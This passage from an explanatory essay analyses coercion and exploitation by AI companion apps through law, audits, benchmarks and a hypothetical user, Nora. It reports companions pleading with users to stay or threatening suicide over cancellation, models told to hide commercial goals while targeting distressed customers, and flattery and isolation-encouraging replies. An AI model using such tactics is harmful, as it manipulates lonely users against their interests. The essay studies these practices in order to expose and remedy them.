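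A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury, which would help a case about $5 calls. But the FTC also said that emotional harm alone would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a case based only on users' grief or guilt would be difficult.

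The same statement distinguishes coercion from undue influence. Its example of coercion is a seller who takes apart a household appliance to inspect it and won't reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract. An AI companion provider that removed a character's memories in order to sell them back would resemble this seller. The statement's example of undue influence is selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Selling desperate users a companion as a proven treatment for depression, without evidence, would resemble that practice.

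In January 2025, three advocacy groups, including the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker, Luka, marketed it deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. Such a complaint does not oblige the FTC to act. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, but not Luka, to explain how they test their companions, handle data and make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they were not accusations of lawbreaking. It sought the kind of internal information that researchers have lacked.

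Private lawsuits have not produced a clear rule either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Sewell Setzer's mother to proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. The case settled before trial.

### Laws written for companions

Some newer laws deal specifically with AI companions. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Providers must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

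New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Providers must tell all users, not only children, that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours during long conversations. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These laws address some of the most serious dangers but have little to do with coercion or exploitation. A provider could comply with both and still offer the widower a $60 call on his worst night, as long as it reminded him that the caller was software. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, but legislators removed that part.

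China's internet regulator proposed a more direct approach in December 2025, in draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft would prohibit providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It would also ban "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

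Under the draft, a companion would also have to stop promptly when the user asks to leave. An outsider could check compliance by saying goodbye and recording what happens, as in the farewell study. The rule would prohibit "one more thing" as well as the angrier replies, and a regulator would not have to prove that the provider meant to manipulate anyone or that the delay did any harm.

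## A working test for coercion and exploitation, applied to cases

China's draft rule on goodbyes applies whether a delay is coercion, manipulation or exploitation. For many other complaints, the right remedy depends on which of the three occurred. The five questions below combine the philosophical and legal ideas covered so far. No philosopher, court or regulator has proposed them as a set, and people with different views of fairness will answer the last one differently.

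| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does anyone propose to make the user worse off for refusing, and worse off than what? | Chat logs, sales messages, earlier prices, the promises made at sign-up |
| 2. Does this user believe it and act on it? | Chat logs, an interview with the user, cancellation data showing who gave up halfway |
| 3. If there is no threat, does the influence bypass or distort the user's judgement? | Records of design experiments, such as tests of different goodbyes |
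| 4. Does the provider gain through something that makes the user vulnerable? | Retention targets, rules that trigger offers, revenue by user group |
| 5. Is the gain unfair, and on which account? | Prices by user group, running costs, refunds and cancellations |

A case is coercive if the user gives in to a threat they believe and a person or company is behind that threat. The questions about gain still apply, because a provider can both coerce and exploit someone with the same message.

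Users can supply the chat logs, but the provider holds most of the other evidence. A retention target alone proves little, because every subscription business has one. A separate target for customers whom the provider's software has classed as lonely would count against the provider. A user's own account may not settle whether an influence distorted their judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influenced them.

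### Comparing how chatbots treat different users

To find out whether a provider treats lonely people differently from everyone else, an auditor has to compare matched users, because one person's chat log can't show a difference. Jiang and colleagues did this with their customer assistants. They paired each customer who wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with an otherwise identical customer who wrote that money was not an issue. They then measured how often the assistant used each customer's situation to push the company's option, with and without the hidden instruction.

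They then subtracted twice:

targeting = (increase among vulnerable customers) − (increase among their twins)

Suppose the instruction raises the rate from 2% to 30% among customers who are short of money and from 2% to 20% among their twins. The increases are 28 and 18 points. Subtracting the twins' increase removes the part that any customer would have experienced and leaves a targeting effect of 10 points, close to the real figure for money trouble among the open models.

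When the researchers told the open models to hide the goal and sound balanced, the effect of money trouble barely changed, but the effect of distress disappeared. The models' most common tactic also varied by situation. When they used the fact that a customer had nobody to talk to, they most often offered to be someone the customer could rely on. This offer sounds odd from an airline's assistant, but companions make it all the time, so an auditor would find it harder to spot in a companion.

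Chat logs are much better evidence of what an assistant did than of who wanted it done. Software that read both the user's message and the assistant's reply recognised exploitative sales pushes with 83% accuracy. But when the models hid the goal, two human annotators could correctly tell whether a company's instruction was behind a push only 56% and 66% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms should require companies to register their commercial goals so that an auditor could look them up.

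Other audits compare users who differ in several ways at once. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested eight companion apps with simulated users in crisis and counted red flags, such as replies that minimised the danger. At the planning stage of a crisis, the apps' replies to an elderly widow averaged 18.5 red flags per trial, compared with 6.6 for a young woman. The gap is alarming, but the two characters differed in both age and circumstances, so the cause is unclear. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) handles this better. It combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intents to create 30 simulated users, so an auditor can hold the intent constant and change only the vulnerability.

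### Inferring response policies from real conversations

Simulated users can't show how a chatbot treats someone it has talked to for weeks, so Chu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation. Users donated 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. Another 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

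A language model sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside cause (such as a death), distress without one, a request for help, a statement of an important belief, or nothing vulnerable. It also sorted the chatbots' replies into seven kinds, including practical advice, follow-up questions, expressions of care, validation of feelings and agreement with a belief. Another kind covered pushback, setting boundaries and referring the user elsewhere. The model's labels matched those of two researchers about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other, but it missed roughly two thirds of the replies that involved pushback, boundaries or referrals.

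The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour that earns them, whereas the inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. They first counted how often each kind of reply led to each state in the user's next message. An algorithm then searched for a reward for every combination of state and reply, so that a chatbot pursuing those rewards would behave like the real one. It assumes that the chatbot usually, but not always, chooses the more valuable reply. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run value of reply *a* in state *s*, the probability of that reply is

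π(*a* | *s*) = e^*Q*(*s*, *a*) ÷ (the sum of e^*Q*(*s*, *b*) over every possible reply *b*)

With only two possible replies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the chatbot would choose the better one about 73% of the time.

Chu and colleagues call the resulting set of probabilities a response policy. It describes what the chatbot tends to do next, but can't show what the company trained it to do. Simply counting replies predicted behaviour almost as well overall, but the inferred policy predicted it better in rare situations, including some of the most important for safety.

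When users expressed distress that had no outside cause, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the sample mixed 112 different characters.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its rate of follow-up questions fell by about 8 points a week when users expressed distress without an outside cause, and by 6.5 points a week when there was one. When there was no outside cause, the combined category of pushback, boundaries and referrals rose by nearly 4 points a week. Only 8% of that was pushback, and the rest was the chatbot setting boundaries or sending people elsewhere. The mix of user states stayed stable from week to week, so it doesn't explain the change, though people may have disclosed more serious things within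 each state. The study had repeated sessions only for GPT-4.1, so it can't show whether Replika or Character.AI changes in the same way.

The researchers also compared groups of users on each platform. They measured psychological risk using depression, anxiety and loneliness scores, and the strength of the bond by how engaged users were and how human the companion seemed to them.

| Users | Chatbot | Situation | Difference from other users |
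|---|---|---|---|
| Higher psychological risk | GPT-4.1 | Distress with an outside cause | 27 points fewer follow-up questions |
| Higher psychological risk | Replika | Distress without an outside cause | 26 points more follow-up questions |
| Stronger bond | GPT-4.1 | Request for help | 10 points more care, 19 points less advice |
| Stronger bond | Replika | Distress with an outside cause | 28 points more advice |
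| Stronger bond | Character.AI | Distress with an outside cause | 22 points more validation |

Chu and colleagues treat all of these differences as exploratory. Some groups were very small, with only 12 Replika conversations from weakly bonded users, and none of the differences in the table passed the strictest correction for making so many comparisons. Five differences outside the table did pass, but they concerned what people talked about rather than who they were.

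It is also debatable which differences are bad. Chu and colleagues see the decline in follow-up questions as a loss, because questions can help distressed people think instead of brooding. Chen and Hiniker, however, count the question at the end of nearly every companion's reply as coaxing. Each view seems right about some of the questions companions ask. Asking what happened at the funeral is attentive, but asking for more after someone has said they feel better mainly prolongs the session.

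A difference in treatment doesn't show exploitation unless the provider gains from it. OpenAI probably earned nothing from asking unhappy people fewer questions. It would be much more suspicious if a companion grew warmer towards strongly bonded subscribers in the week before their renewal. Someone with the conversations and the renewal dates could use the same method to detect that.

### What benchmarks found in 2026

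A benchmark puts many models through the same situations and scores them by the same rules. An older benchmark, DarkBench, found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 conversations. In each conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 played a teenage or adult user for up to six exchanges, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transcript.

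The models avoided the harmful behaviour under test in 53.1% of conversations overall, but in only 35% of those about emotional dependence. They did especially badly on some behaviours common in companions:

| Behaviour | Conversations in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Encouraging the user to return or keep talking | 1.7% |
| Using pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
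| Excessive flattery and praise | 36.7% |

Each behaviour had 60 conversations, so 1.7% means a model avoided encouraging further contact just once. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on emotional dependence, avoiding the harmful behaviours 59.7% of the time, though it may have had an advantage because it also played the users. Models claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults.

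The simulated users were trying to provoke the behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Reviewers thought the users applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations sampled. The judge was fairly reliable, since most human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But encouraging someone to keep talking can be innocent, as in "let me know how the interview goes", so the benchmark is better evidence of how readily general chatbots act like companions than of whether they manipulate anyone.

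*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 28 AI companions gave good support over 20 exchanges in Chinese and English. The simulated users disclosed more only when the companion earned it. In one example, a woman is frightened of her coming wedding. She withdraws when the companion calls her fear normal and predicts a happy marriage, but says more when it recognises that she is afraid of losing control of her life. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was offering warmth instead of real support.

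This matters for judging whether a subscription is fair. If a provider advertises emotional support and sells something that only sounds supportive, customers get less than they paid for, even at the usual price. But Liu and colleagues used simulated users and AI judges, so we can't tell from their rankings whether a particular subscriber was better off.

### One user in five situations

Nora is an invented user. She is divorced, lost her job in the spring and has little confidence left. For two years she has paid $20 a month, the same price a new customer pays, to talk to a companion called Theo. She hasn't asked for a jealous or tragic role-play.

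In one version of her story, Nora says she is going to bed and Theo replies, "Please stay. I can't bear it when you go." He attaches no penalty to her leaving, so this is manipulation, not a threat. If Nora pays a flat subscription, the provider can profit from this only through renewals.

Suppose the provider tested the plea on 2,000 subscribers, half of them lonely. It sent 1,000 a plain goodbye, and 900 renewed. It sent the other 1,000 the plea, and 930 renewed. The plea earned an extra 30 × $20 = $600 a month. If 25 of the 30 extra renewals came from lonely users, the provider gained mainly through their loneliness. Goodin would call this exploitation because the provider took advantage of people it should have protected. Wertheimer's price test would not identify it as exploitation because everyone paid the ordinary $20. Without records like these, an outsider could show that the plea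 was manipulative but not that it was exploitative.

Now suppose Nora says she wants to cancel, and Theo says he will kill himself if she does. The threat attaches a penalty to cancelling, and it would leave her worse off on any sensible baseline, because nobody should have to endure that to end a subscription. Whether the threat is credible depends on what she believes. The young woman who received a similar message from Character.AI knew that her companion wasn't real, but another woman told Chen and Hiniker that hers "probably really did love me". People can also respond to a machine's displays of distress without being deceived. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had objected to being turned off.

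If Nora stays because she believes Theo will die, the threat has worked on her. A chat log in which she begs him not to do it, followed by an unfinished cancellation form, would be good evidence of this. But if the model produced the threat by itself, nobody coerced her unless the provider knew that such messages kept people subscribed and left them in place for that reason. In that case, the provider also exploited her by taking $20 a month that she had decided to stop paying.

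The clearest case of both wrongs involves Theo's memories. Nora stops paying to save money. The provider had promised to keep a companion's memories for a year after a user cancels, but a week later it emails her that it will delete Theo's on Friday unless she resumes at $45 a month. New customers still pay $20, and storing the text costs almost nothing, but Nora pays the $45.

The email is a threat whether we compare deletion with what she expected or with what the provider owed her. The threat is credible because the provider controls the servers, and she pays to prevent the loss. The provider also uses her attachment to Theo to charge her $25 a month more than its normal price. This is unfair on Wertheimer's account because of the price, on Vrousalis's because the provider uses its power over her to enrich itself, and on Goodin's because it takes advantage of someone who depends on it.

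On most accounts, the same deadline would be neither coercive nor exploitative if the provider had said from the start that it stored memories only for subscribers, had charged the usual $20 to return, and had let her download everything first. The deadline would then be a reminder of terms she had accepted.

In another version, Nora is still a subscriber when she writes late at night that nobody has asked how she is in weeks. A banner offers her voice calls for another $15 a month, the standard price. She can ignore it and lose nothing, so there is no threat. The banner is honest and clear, but it may reach her when she is least able to judge the offer.

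The provider's trigger rules would show whether her message prompted the banner. An outsider could test this by running pairs of accounts that were online at the same hour and for the same length of time, with one describing a lonely evening and the other a pleasant one. Cancellation data would help show whether distress distorted people's judgement. If 40% of those who bought after a despairing message cancelled within three days, compared with 10% of other buyers, many of them probably regretted buying. Equal rates would suggest otherwise, though they mean little when cancelling is difficult. Goodin could object to the timing in either case, but Wertheimer could object only to the price.

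Finally, suppose Nora pays $20 like everyone else. Theo says goodnight when she does, the app keeps sales messages out of their conversations, and she can take her chats elsewhere. This is neither coercive nor exploitative. The provider earns money because she is lonely, but a café also earns money from people who want company. The arrangement might still be exploitative, but only by a standard as demanding as Sample's.

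A satisfied customer can pay a reasonable price and still be under manipulative influence. One man told Chen and Hiniker that the $40 he paid was worth it because his companion helped his mental health. But he felt understood partly because the companion had falsely told him that its own family hated its autism. He had also tried to leave one of his apps and couldn't stick to his decision.

### Why the label matters for remedies

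The remedy for coercion is to remove the threat. Nora's provider should keep the memories it promised to keep, refund what she paid to save them and stop sending the email. Lowering the price to $20 would not be enough, because she would still be paying to prevent a loss that the provider had no right to impose.

The late-night offer contains no threat to remove. Banning voice calls would take away something Nora might want on a better day, so it makes more sense to limit what the provider can gain from her distress, for example by giving every buyer a week to cancel for a full refund. If she were paying more than other people, the provider should charge her the new-customer price. A duty of care could also require the provider to check whether its offers sell especially well to unhappy users, and to change them if they do.

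A ban on offers after despairing messages would be more targeted, but the provider would have to monitor users' moods to comply. Keeping all sales messages out of conversations avoids that problem, though the provider would lose some legitimate sales, since a few people do want to buy something during a chat.

Making it easier to leave helps against both coercion and exploitation. If Nora could move Theo and his memories to another app, the threat to delete them would be much weaker, and the provider would find it harder to charge her more than its rivals do. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. They also describe the FTC's case against Match Group, a dating company that had used notices of fake romantic interest to sell subscriptions. A permanent order restricted its deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. These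 are sensible remedies for manipulation because they correct false beliefs and make it easier for users to cancel if they change their minds.

Using the wrong label can also weaken a complaint. If Nora calls the late-night offer coercive, the provider can answer that she was free to ignore it. If she calls the threat to delete Theo's memories merely exploitative, the provider can cut the price to $20 and say it has solved the problem.

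### From remedies to design

A remedy is more likely to last if it changes the cause of the behaviour. Knox and colleagues offer a framework for looking for causes, a diagram with arrows from causes to traits of AI companions and from those traits to harms. The causes include commercial incentives, training for the wrong objective and jealous characters in the training data. The harms include reduced autonomy, worse human relationships and lost money. They analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen others. The table applies the framework to Nora.

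| Nora's situation | Closest trait | Possible causes | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo pleads with her to stay | High attachment anxiety | Training for engagement, jealous characters in the training data | Supportive goodbyes and encouragement to see friends |
| Theo threatens suicide | Tendency to make users protective | Making characters believable, commercial incentives | No expressions of fear or suffering by default |
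| The provider threatens to delete memories | Vulnerability to the product being withdrawn | Commercial incentives, no standard format for moving data | A published closure plan and portable memories |
| The app offers calls during distress | None of the four | Commercial incentives | Limits on sales practices, with records of harm as well as revenue |

The same trait can have several causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he wasn't happy with his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Bing wasn't selling a romantic subscription, so the jealousy may well have come from its training text. If Theo's pleas have the same origin, changing the provider's revenue targets won't stop them. But if they come from training for engagement, an instruction to say goodbye politely may only move the problem elsewhere, as filtering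 did with Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot.

Knox and colleagues describe their arrows as hypotheses, and most remain untested. A provider could test one by training two versions of Theo, one for longer sessions and one for how users say they feel a month later, and randomly assigning subscribers to them. If only the version trained for longer sessions became clingy, that would be good evidence that the training objective caused it. Knox and colleagues want companies to publish such evaluations even when the results are negative.

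Their definition of harm also helps in choosing remedies. They count a user as harmed if the user is worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Nora might be happier with Theo than alone and still be harmed by his pleas, because a version of Theo that let her sleep would be better for her. A provider therefore can't defend a bad design just by showing that the companion does some good. This standard doesn't test for exploitation, though, because Nora could benefit from a companion on balance and still unfairly give up too much in return.

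Some of their proposals carry risks. Knox and colleagues worry that relationships with companions have no natural end, and suggest that a character could gradually become more independent or leave on good terms, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did. That might spare users the guilt of abandoning a character, but it could also hurt people who never wanted the relationship to end, as Replika's users found when their characters changed overnight. A provider that controlled when Theo left could also charge Nora to delay the departure.
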